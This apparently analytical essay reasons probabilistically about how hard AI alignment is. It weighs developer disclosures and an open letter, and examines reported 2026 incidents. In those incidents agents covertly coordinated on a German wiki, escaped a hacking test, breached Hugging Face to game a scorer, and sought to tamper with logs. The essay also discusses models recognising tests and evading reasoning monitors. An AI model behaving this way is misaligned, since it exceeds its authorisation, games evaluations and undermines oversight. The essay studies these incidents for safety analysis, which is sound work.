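| 3,000 years | 33% | 95,000 years | 10% |
| 27,000 years | 49% | 285,000 years | 15% |

Someone who thinks the field has wasted nine-tenths of its time should put the chance of a really enormous problem at 25%, and someone who thinks it has wasted none should put it at 33%. The dispute over the quality of past research therefore matters less for this question than the people arguing about it tend to assume. It matters much more for deciding what researchers should do next.

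Wentworth assumes that most alignment research is misdirected and explains how that could have happened. He also says that researchers would drift towards easy questions even if those were the right ones, so the drift alone doesn't show that their work is misdirected. One critic compared his complaint to that of older language researchers who insisted that work on neural networks didn't address the true nature of language. The networks kept improving anyway, and piecemeal alignment work might add up in the same way.

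His explanation also depends on the problem being hard for the people who try it. If the central questions were easy, Alice would have made progress in her few months and kept her funding. But a new graduate's failure to make progress in a few months is only weak evidence that the questions are hard. Wentworth thinks they need roughly the ability of a postdoctoral physicist, and that the field recruits mostly through university clubs whose members aren't at that level. In his experience, physicists who understand the hard parts usually see somewhere to start. He thinks *c* in the earlier formula is too low and that better recruitment could raise it. Still, seeing somewhere to start is much less than solving the problem, and others who have worked on such foundational questions for years say the questions are very hard.

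### How far the work has come

Cotton-Barratt's threshold leaves no room for partial progress, but many researchers believe they have made some. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even without further progress on alignment. Both men changed their minds before the incidents of summer 2026.

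Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise more capable AI) had worked better than he expected, even though people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. Good results are stronger evidence that a problem is easy when less effort went into them, just as a careless developer's success is stronger evidence than a careful one's.

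Some of the progress came from outside alignment research. In 2019 prominent AI scientists were still debating whether anyone could get an AI to understand human values. Language models then picked up much of that understanding from text their developers had trained them on simply to make better models. Part of the problem that had looked hard needed very little alignment work. This is good evidence that people can overestimate the difficulty of alignment, but it doesn't show that the field is competent.

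But a model can understand human values without acting on them, and the remaining work may differ in kind from the work done so far. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, said researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt expects many methods to fail once models far exceed human ability.

Cotton-Barratt warned that when people split a research problem into smaller questions, one of them may contain nearly all the difficulty, so answering the others hardly helps. Guesses that the field is 10% or 20% done, such as one from early 2026, are therefore hard to interpret. They would be useful if the remaining questions resembled the ones researchers have already answered, just as the unread pages of a long book resemble the ones a proofreader has finished. If most of the difficulty lies in supervising superhuman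 AI, the field could be 80% done by some measures and still have nearly all the hard work ahead.

### Engineering without a science

In 2023, Soares, whose pessimism rests largely on where people put their effort, gave another explanation for the slow progress. He wrote that AI researchers in earlier decades tried and failed to develop a theory of how minds work, and that most of their successors gave up on the idea. Engineers now train enormous networks on enormous amounts of data, which produces capable systems without explaining how they work. Soares thinks we are unlikely to align AI that is smarter than people unless someone develops the missing science.

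He doesn't think alignment researchers can easily fix this themselves. They need to understand an AI to control it, but that understanding would probably also help other people make it more capable sooner. Alignment research would then always lag behind. He also expects companies to offer many competing arguments that their systems are safe, and he doubts that officials could tell the good arguments from the bad without a mature theory to judge them by.

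If Soares is right, counting only alignment researchers understates how much people have tried. Generations of AI scientists worked on theories of the mind, and their failure is also evidence that the task is hard. But they had no working artificial mind to experiment on, and they may have stopped because scaling up networks was more profitable, not because they ran out of ideas. Researchers now have plenty of networks to study, and interpretability is the largest category of safety paper at the three conferences, with 657 of 2,328 papers since 2019. Most of that work is so recent that its failure to produce a full theory is only weak evidence that the task is hard.

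Aschenbrenner disagreed that alignment needs such a theory. He pointed out that deep learning has advanced far more through experiments and intuition than through theory, and he expected alignment to do the same. If he is right, the missing science is weak evidence about how hard alignment is. One objection is that experiments give clear answers only while people can judge the results, and both he and Soares expect people to lose that ability as AI becomes superhuman.

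The difficulty of recognising a good solution also affects the log-uniform calculation. We can rule out values of *D* below 3,000 years only if we would have noticed a solution. If someone had already found a method that works on superintelligence, nobody could currently confirm that it does. The lack of an accepted solution is therefore weaker evidence that finding one takes enormous effort. This is little comfort, because a developer that can't identify the right method may use one that fails.

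### Whether confusion is a sign of a hard problem

Alignment researchers disagree about which problems matter, which methods are promising and what would count as progress. Even able people look confused when they work on something very hard, so this disagreement doesn't show that the researchers are incompetent or that better ones would do better. The four-case table assumed that a developer's carefulness was independent of how hard alignment is. Researchers' apparent competence depends on that difficulty even if their real competence doesn't, because we judge them partly by their progress on alignment.

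Confusion among alignment researchers is weaker evidence that alignment is hard if easy problems often produce confusion too. Suppose that a small, young field looks confused 90% of the time if its problem is hard and 70% of the time if it is easy. Seeing the confusion then raises the probability of a hard problem from 50% to only 56%. A large field that has existed for decades might look confused 70% of the time if its problem is hard but only 20% of the time if it is easy, since someone would usually have sorted things out by then. Seeing confusion in that field raises the probability from 50% to 78%. These figures are illustrative, but confusion among alignment researchers was probably weak evidence when there were 100 of them and will be stronger evidence if it continues as the field grows.

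Confusion can also end suddenly. Wilbur Wright once thought that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later he helped build the first powered aeroplane to fly. Researchers working on unsolved problems tend to feel lost whether they are two years from an answer or fifty. Such stories can mislead, though, because people retell the ones in which the confusion ended.

By one very rough estimate, mathematicians have spent 3,000 to 6,000 person-years on P versus NP since 1971, about as much as the lower estimates for alignment. They haven't solved it either, and few people would blame that on incompetence. They have proved that several general approaches can't work, so they understand the problem well enough to explain their own failures. This makes their lack of a solution strong evidence that the problem is hard. Alignment researchers have fewer results of this kind, so it is harder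 to tell whether their slow progress is due to the difficulty of the problem or the shortcomings of the field.

How competent researchers appear depends on how hard their problem is, so people can easily reason in a circle. Someone might conclude that alignment researchers are weak because they have produced few results, and then blame the lack of results on weak researchers rather than on the difficulty of alignment. The lack of results can't both prove incompetence and be explained away by it. As with an incident, a failure with no other information should make it more probable both that the problem is hard and that the people are weak.

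To tell whether progress is slow because of the problem or the researchers, we need evidence of the researchers' ability from outside alignment. Wentworth's physicists could provide it, because they had already shown their ability on other problems. If many people with strong records elsewhere moved into alignment and were still stuck after ten years, it would be much harder to blame the researchers. If they made rapid progress where others had failed, Wentworth would be right that the field had mostly been recruiting the wrong people.

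## Whether developers' honesty changes what their evidence is worth

Much of what the public knows about alignment comes from the companies that build the models. They test systems that nobody else can use, and they choose which results to publish. Alexander Meinke, the head of research at Apollo, complained in NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* that outsiders have to rely on developers to investigate incidents thoroughly and report them honestly. He thought recent incidents showed them doing neither. A developer's dishonesty limits how much we can learn from its reports about how hard alignment is, though it doesn't make alignment itself harder.

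### What a reassuring report is worth

Suppose we start with a 50% probability that alignment is hard. A developer tests its model and reports either that the model is aligned or that it isn't. Even a reliable developer's tests make mistakes, so suppose it reports "aligned" 90% of the time if the problem is easy and 20% of the time if it is hard. After such a report,

P(hard | "aligned") = 20 / (20 + 90) = 18%

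An unreliable developer might report "aligned" 95% of the time however hard the problem is. Its report leaves the probability at 50%, because we could have predicted that report without knowing anything about the model.

If we trusted a report and then learned that the developer would have said the same thing whatever the truth was, our estimate should rise from 18% back to 50%, where it was before the report. Distrust alone gives us no reason to go above 50%. For that we would need evidence about the problem itself, such as the test results that the developer hid.

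We usually don't know whether a developer is reliable. If both kinds are equally likely, a report of "aligned" lowers the probability of a hard problem to 38%. It also raises the probability that the developer is unreliable from 50% to 63%, because unreliable developers give that report more often.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, cites a result published by OpenAI, which scanned "tens of millions" of records of its models' work as coding agents and found no high-severity incidents. How much this should reassure us depends on whether OpenAI would have published a bad result, and on how reliably the scan could detect such incidents. The scan covered ordinary programming work, so it is weaker evidence about agents that run for days without supervision.

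An honest developer can still give an unreliable report. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) that models now know when people are testing them and think about it. If a misaligned model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, an honest developer might report "aligned" 60% of the time when alignment is hard, instead of 20%. Its report would then lower the probability that alignment is hard only to 40%. Better tests might reduce this problem, but better character wouldn't.

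### Managers and engineers at NASA

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident and wrote an appendix to its report on the shuttle's reliability. He found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

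NASA lost Challenger on the programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% on the engineers' figure and 0.025% on the managers', so the accident was about 900 times as likely if the engineers were right. Someone who considered only these two figures, and was 99% sure of the managers' before the accident, should have been about 90% sure of the engineers' after it. When the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

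After rejecting the managers' figure, Feynman looked at the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets instead of assuming the worst. They had failed on about 1 in 25 of nearly 2,900 flights. That count included the first few flights of new designs, so he thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. In practice, going back to the prior means ignoring the institution's claim, as he did, and working from the other evidence available.

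Feynman suggested that the managers may have given their figure to reassure the government and keep its funding, or that they may have sincerely believed it because they communicated so badly with their engineers. The first would be a failure of character and the second a failure of competence. Anyone deciding whether to fly on the shuttle should have discounted the figure just as heavily in either case.

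AI companies may not have the split Feynman found between worried engineers and confident managers. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Samuel Marks as writing that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. If they are right, we should discount leaders' public statements but not their beliefs. But both men were describing their colleagues from memory, whereas Feynman had numbers from each group.

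### Admissions

An admission of misalignment can be stronger evidence that the problem is hard when it comes from a developer that is reluctant to make one. The reliable developer described above admits to misalignment 80% of the time if the problem is hard and 10% of the time if it is easy, so its admission raises the probability of a hard problem from 50% to 89%. Suppose a more reluctant developer admits to misalignment 30% of the time if the problem is hard and 2% of the time if it is easy. Its admission raises the probability from 50% to 94%.

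| Developer | Reports "aligned" if easy | Reports "aligned" if hard | P(hard) after "aligned" | P(hard) after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 90% | 20% | 18% | 89% |
| Honest, but its models recognise tests | 90% | 60% | 40% | 80% |
| Reluctant to admit faults | 98% | 70% | 42% | 94% |
| Nearly always reports "aligned" | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

Reluctance doesn't always make an admission more convincing. If a developer hid half its bad results at random, it would make admissions 40% of the time on a hard problem and 5% of the time on an easy one. After an admission, the probability that the problem is hard would still be 89%. The reluctant developer's admissions in the table are stronger evidence because it hides a larger share of its bad results when the problem is easy. That could happen if the faults of an easy problem tend to be minor and so easier to hide. But we learn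 less from this developer overall, because it rarely admits anything and its good reports are weak evidence that the problem is easy.

OpenAI's own evaluations found that the written reasoning of Astra, the model it released in September 2026, revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's had, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*. This looks like a reluctant admission, since it is hard to see how it would help to sell the model, so we can give it more weight than a claim that monitoring had improved. It is evidence that supervising AI by reading its reasoning is getting harder, at least with OpenAI's methods.

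After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger acknowledged that Anthropic still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence and wasn't "clearly on track" to manage it. As the company's head of alignment science, he would probably know if it had such a plan, and he would have good reason to mention it.

A forced admission is worth much less. If outsiders have already published the evidence, a company may confirm an incident only because denying it would be futile. We should then base our estimate on the outsiders' evidence. The next incident roughly fits this pattern.

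### The German wiki

On 4 September 2026, the Reuters journalists Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that AI agents had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers. From May onwards, the agents used the site as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks and avoid detection. About half of them had names suggesting a link to OpenAI. When the site's moderator began deleting their pages in June, the agents backed them up.

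Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Four people said attempts inside the company to widen its investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged any investigation. It also said the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so wouldn't have belonged in its report on that incident.

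After the story came out, OpenAI confirmed the incident, called it similar to cases it had already disclosed, and pointed out that the industry has no standard for such disclosures. This defence has some merit. The contents page of OpenAI's August technical report on the break-in lists a section on agents communicating with each other in unexpected ways in May, so the company had told the public about related behaviour, though through a different channel. The European Commission also confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. A report sent before the Reuters story would reflect much better on OpenAI than one sent after it. However, Pat Ryan, a member of the US Congress, said he and a colleague had asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack, and that the company had refused to answer.

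The agents' behaviour and the company's silence are evidence about different things. The behaviour bears on how hard alignment is, and would have done so just as much if OpenAI had announced it in June. It adds to the evidence from the Hugging Face incident, because people had often explained earlier misconduct as a by-product of tests that ask models to hack. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that the new findings suggested the problem may extend beyond such tests. But both cases involved OpenAI's agents and occurred within a few months of each other, so they may share a cause in training, and we shouldn't count them as fully independent.

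The silence is evidence about OpenAI, and it gives us less reason to be reassured by the company's other reports, including the scan of coding records. It may also suggest that OpenAI has more bad news to hide, but less strongly if the company withholds good results too, as companies do, for example, to protect trade secrets. Suppose we know that the reliable developer in the table has run its tests. If it now publishes all its good results and no bad ones, we can infer from its silence that the results were bad, and the probability of a hard problem rises to 89%, just as it would after an admission. If it also withholds half its good results, its silence raises the probability only to 62%.

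### What the outside investigators could see

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited two people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days at its offices, then extended this to six. It chose the dates the investigation would cover and agreed with them on seven questions, one of which it had added. The investigation was not to examine how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Answering those questions would do the most to show whether the difficulty of alignment or OpenAI's carelessness was to blame.

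OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they noted in the text. They said in a footnote that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stood by their findings. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR have to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access.

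These pressures mostly favour OpenAI, so they give us no reason to discount a damaging finding in the report, but they do mean that the absence of one shouldn't reassure us much. The report did contain damaging findings, and NPR noted that the attack was much larger and more severe than people had first been told. There may also be a weaker pressure in the other direction, since people who work at AI safety groups tend to be worried about AI already.

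The agents also broke into part of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which Daniel Kokotajlo and other researchers considered much more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face. No outsider investigated this break-in, and OpenAI has published few details about it, so what we believe about it depends almost entirely on how far we trust the company.

### Selection by disclosure

Suppose two developers each have ten incidents in a year. One discloses 80% of them and the other 20%, so the public hears of eight at the first and two at the second. Anyone who compares only these counts will conclude that the more open developer is four times as bad. We could correct the counts by dividing each by the developer's disclosure rate, but nobody outside the companies knows those rates.

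A developer's record of no disclosed incidents can be very weak evidence that it had none. If a developer has ten incidents and independently discloses each with a probability of 20%, it has an 11% chance of disclosing none. If the probability is 5%, the chance is 60%.

The Decoder reported that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped their test environments or faked results. This is a minimum, since it can't include incidents that nobody has revealed. If we treated it as a full count, we would underestimate how often things go wrong and probably how hard alignment is. We could make the opposite mistake when disclosure improves. OpenAI says it is working on a framework for reporting misalignment. If that raised its disclosure rate from 20% to 80%, its published incidents would quadruple even if its models behaved as before.

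Outsiders can find some incidents without a company's help, but these tend to be incidents in which containment failed. The agents on the German wiki left their messages where anyone could read them. Within days of the first report, volunteers were finding other sites that agents had used, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). If the agents had left the same messages on a company's internal server, no volunteer could have found them.

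We could use the overlap between the two sources to estimate how much is missing, as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and checking what share of the next catch is marked. If a company had disclosed 20 incidents and outsiders independently found 10, of which 5 were already on the company's list, we would guess that the company discloses about half its incidents and has had about 40. The estimate would be too low if large, conspicuous incidents were more likely to appear on both lists. We would also have to leave out admissions prompted by outsiders' discoveries, such as OpenAI's confirmation about the wiki.

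Public reactions can make disclosure more selective. Companies have a reason to disclose less if people treat every disclosed incident as proof of carelessness and assume that silent companies are careful. A legal duty to report would help, but the American rules are weak. California requires companies to report "critical" incidents, and NPR found that OpenAI's didn't meet the threshold. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, though these reports don't necessarily become public.

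### Whether warnings are marketing

Some people regard AI companies' public warnings about AI as advertising. When Anthropic called in June 2026 for a way to pause AI development, the technology writer Karl Bode, in *Selling You The End Of The World*, described the coverage as free marketing for a company that wants people to overestimate its software. Newport, in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, accused the companies of solemnly describing the harm their models will do while acting helpless to prevent it. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face attack was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reported a related complaint from investors, that the leading companies want regulation to shut out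 competitors.

If companies would issue the same warnings whatever they had found, the warnings shouldn't change our estimate of how hard alignment is. Suppose a company would warn the public 60% of the time if alignment is hard and 50% of the time if it is easy. A warning then raises the probability that alignment is hard only from 50% to about 55%. Some people take companies' marketing motive for issuing warnings as a sign that the danger isn't real, but the motive only makes the warnings weaker evidence of danger. Treating a dishonest reassurance as proof of danger is the same mistake.

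Marketing is a better reason to discount what a company claims about its models' power than what it admits about its failure to control them. A company can attract customers by announcing that its AI is extraordinarily powerful, but it is less likely to attract them by announcing that its agents ignored the limits of their task and broke into another business, since customers would have to give such agents access to their own files. The wish for regulation, however, might explain both kinds of warning.

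### Coxon's resignation

Coxon denied that the warnings were "a marketing stunt", and the way he left Anthropic makes this easier to believe in his case. He told Axios that he had worked there for four months and left two months before he would have received any equity. He still had equity in OpenAI, where he had worked before, but accusing both companies of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise its value.

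The researcher who quit Anthropic gave up money, which is good evidence that he was sincere but doesn't show that he was right. Much of what he said is about developers and the race between them. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they are under, but he didn't call it fake. He hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected the pressure to make companies cut corners. These claims should affect our estimate of the risk more than our estimate of how hard alignment is.

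Coxon made two claims that bear more directly on how hard alignment is. The first was that nobody yet knows how to control these systems safely. Hubinger and others who stayed at Anthropic say the same, so Coxon's resignation adds little support for it. The second was that models routinely recognise when they are being tested. Other researchers can check this, so its value as evidence depends much less on his character.

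Newport gives a reason to discount even sincere insiders. He suspects that an almost religious belief in superintelligence drives the companies more than profit does, and he thinks they could stop developing their most hazardous agents with almost no effect on projected revenue. If their employees already believed when they were hired that AI might kill everyone, their fear is weak evidence about what they have seen since. A change of mind would be better evidence. Axios reported that the dozens of insiders its journalists had talked to over several months sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned". But some of that change may have come from the Hugging Face attack, which outsiders know about too.

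### The open letter as testimony

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter adds testimony from many more people, but its vague wording makes each signature weaker evidence of what the signatory believes. Signatories agreed that there is "a real risk" of AI development accelerating beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. Someone could sign that while believing that alignment is fairly easy and only needs a little more time. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought the wording was deliberately ambiguous and approved, because it let more people sign. Nate Soares complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's break-ins, while signatories might mean the end of humanity.

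*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the day the letter appeared, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The signatures are far from independent evidence, because the signatories work together, read the same internal results and had all just heard about the Hugging Face attack. If the signatures were independent, and each were only 1.1 times as likely if alignment is hard as if it is easy, together they would multiply the odds that it is hard by about 10^47, which would make anyone certain. Coxon also signed, so his signature and his resignation are evidence from the same person.

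Signing also carried fairly little risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signatories at those two companies were therefore supporting their employer's position. But the signatories' companies are normally fierce competitors (Fortune, 2026), so a joint statement is a poor way for any one of them to promote its models over the others', though it could still serve an interest they share.

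By one count in Mowshowitz's post, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google, including DeepMind. All three are working on the same problem, so the differences are hardly evidence about how hard alignment is. They probably reflect whom each company hires and how actively the organisers recruited there.

Some signatories added comments that are more useful than their signatures. One signatory from Google DeepMind wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". This claim is about alignment itself, and anyone who has such a test can prove it wrong.

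## The Hugging Face attack of July 2026: a hard problem or poor precautions

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI restarted a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well AI models can hack. Tens of thousands of agents were each given a piece of software with a known flaw and had to exploit it to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, to find out what they could do. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and out of contact with one another.

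About 1,200 agents nevertheless found a way to exchange messages. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files from less than a week. Some agents reached the internet, and between 11 and 13 July about 700 helped break into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

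The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers, as people first assumed. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out a shortcut to the hidden data. But they had read a published description of the test and expected the scorer to fail anyone who hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check for this, so the agents could have handed in the data and passed.

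### How people explained it

Many AI safety researchers saw the attack as a failure of alignment that better containment wouldn't fix. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, wrote that developers needed to fix the way they train models, and added, "We do not know how to do that." He pointed out that Britain's AI Security Institute had found some cheating in the models of every company it tested. He dismissed the view that OpenAI had just set up its servers badly, since the agents had found a flaw nobody knew about. He also rejected the excuse that OpenAI had told the agents to hack, comparing it to a bank robber saying that someone had told him to make money.

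Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, had expected to find a few agents that had broken out separately. She concluded that the attack was far more severe than any earlier publicly known misalignment incident. She wrote that, compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months before, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thought that within another six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Her assessment mainly concerns the danger rather than how hard alignment is.

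In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander attributes the attack to how models are trained. He argues that rewarding them for success at tasks such as coding and hacking gives them goals based on that success, which they may then pursue in ways nobody intended. If he is right, every company that trains agents this way has the same problem, however good its security is.

Security practitioners tended to see the attack as a failure to take basic precautions. Rich Mogull, chief analyst of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, wrote in *The Model Did Exactly What We Asked* (2026) that a practitioner would recognise every move in the attack as routine. He said the defences were ones "we already preach", such as strict limits on outgoing connections and systems designed on the assumption that an attacker is already inside. Alex Stamos, former head of security at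 Facebook, said that the model had done what OpenAI asked of it.

But Mogull also called the attack a "textbook alignment failure". He thought OpenAI had a defensible reason for switching off the filters, and he said his article wasn't about anyone being negligent in the moment. A security specialist can find it disturbing that the agents had to be stopped, even if he believes ordinary precautions would have been enough to stop them.

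The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan look for a middle ground in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They agree with the security practitioners that OpenAI did too little to control its agents and that known methods would have prevented the attack, but they don't think those methods will always be enough. As agents improve, they argue, controlling them will require new research, tools that put existing research into practice, and rules that make companies use those tools. They expect extra money to do more good if companies spend it on control than on alignment.

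Kapoor and Narayanan also said the incidents had changed their minds. They had been "too confident that companies would take basic control precautions", and they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. The first update is about developers and the second is about AI capability. Someone could make both in full without changing their estimate of how hard alignment is.

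According to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI first understood the attack primarily as a security issue. Over the summer, it came to conclude that the cause was models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". OpenAI also published details of its training that reflect badly on it, so the later explanation was more than a convenient excuse.

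### Why the agents got out

These explanations conflict less than they seem to. The agents tried to cheat by attacking systems that had nothing to do with their task, and poor containment can explain why they succeeded but not why they tried.

The evidence that OpenAI was careless about containment is strong, and most of it comes from the company itself. According to OpenAI, one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June staff traced an alarm from a monitoring tool to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed an internal service, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of it. The company made repairs and restarted the tests two days later. The leaders handling the response didn't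 know how significant the messages between agents were.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have".

The lack of monitoring is harder to excuse than the missing filters, because watching a model doesn't interfere with a test of how well it hacks. OpenAI already had a system that searched its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but hadn't applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version it was using by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Instead, OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it.

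OpenAI had tested the environment, and the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about, so a careful company might also have had agents escape. But it would probably have acted on one of the warnings in May, June or early July.

### Why they tried

The instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail. Many agents recognised that they were going beyond these instructions. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This counts against the claim that the agents simply did as OpenAI asked.

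A day after OpenAI disclosed its role, *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University as saying that the models hadn't deviated from the fundamental goal they had been set. He was more worried about a model that pretends to pursue its assigned goal while secretly pursuing another, and he saw no sign of that here. The investigators later found that some agents had drifted from the goal by giving up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. At least 20% of the agents they studied had also shown a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to fool the automatic scorer, not people. The attack is therefore good evidence that developers struggle to make agents respect limits, but much weaker evidence that agents have long-term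 goals they hide from their developers.

Impossible tasks were one cause of the cheating. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and *ExploitGym* estimates that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved in the intended way. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the models had also concluded that some of their tasks were impossible, which seems to have motivated them to cheat. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% came from the unsolved 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to join in.

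Wijk and colleagues agreed that impossible tasks drove agents to search widely for ways to cheat. But the impossibility of a task explains when agents cheat better than it explains why they cheat. A well-aligned agent that couldn't do its task would report this and stop. If impossible tasks multiply the chance of cheating by the same factor whether alignment is hard or easy, then learning that the tasks were impossible doesn't change our estimate of how hard alignment is.

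OpenAI's training is a better candidate for explaining the attempt away, because it may have taught the agents to cheat. In one case OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original and copied it, and training rewarded it. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that agents had probed systems outside their task increasingly often during one of the training runs that produced the research model. It also found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had become more common.

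Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, suspected that the models had nothing to hold them back because developers add safety behaviour late in training. He thought this could also explain, though not excuse, the lax monitoring. His suggestion fits the unreleased research model better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had finished and released. Copies of Sol made up only about 5% of the agents involved, but they also joined in.

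The behaviour began before the hacking tests. On 8 May, an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet, and the task referred to files it couldn't open because OpenAI had blocked its internet access. It tried to reach them by breaking through an internal service. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* lists conditions that make this kind of cheating likely: a very difficult task, success judged only by the final answer, a wide choice of tools, and no penalty for harming others. These conditions are fairly ordinary, although OpenAI described the July attack as the result of a "rare and unexpected confluence of events".

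The spreadsheet case also shows that whether a model tries to escape and whether it succeeds aren't fully separate questions. OpenAI trained the research model while agents could already reach the internet and leave each other messages. Poor containment in May may therefore have given the model a chance to learn what it did in July and be rewarded for it.

### Negligence, malice or recklessness

The Effective Altruism Forum post mentioned earlier attributed the agents' loyalty to one another to gross negligence, malice or recklessness. OpenAI's findings suggest a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI trains its models to divide up work and communicate through an official tool. It believes some agents carried this habit over to situations where they lacked the tool, and that training then reinforced the habit. Models often apply what they have learned too widely, so this could have happened without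 anyone wanting agents to side with each other against people.

"Loyalty" may also be the wrong word for what most of the agents did. The investigators used AI to classify the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. The AI classified 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and only 21 as expressing a wish to help their peers or the group. The investigators didn't check these classifications in detail. Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't."

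The attack can therefore be explained without malice, but OpenAI may still have been negligent. Developers have known for at least ten years that AI systems learn to cheat when cheating earns rewards. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the cheats it has observed, but that the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that agents can solve every task as intended. If moderately more checking would have caught most of the rewarded cheating, OpenAI was careless. If no company could feasibly check its training well enough, the cheating is part of what makes alignment hard.

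### How far each event should move us

We can apply explaining away to the attempt and the escape separately. Suppose the figures in the four-case table now give the chance that agents try to attack an outside system, and "careless" describes only the developer's training. If alignment is easy, that chance is 5% with careful training and 50% with careless training; if alignment is hard, it is 60% and 90%. Suppose also that 80% of attempts succeed under weak containment and 10% under strong containment, however hard alignment is. Before we consider the attack, we assume that training, containment and difficulty are independent, with even odds for each.

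| What we know | P(alignment is hard) | P(careless training) | P(weak containment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 50% |
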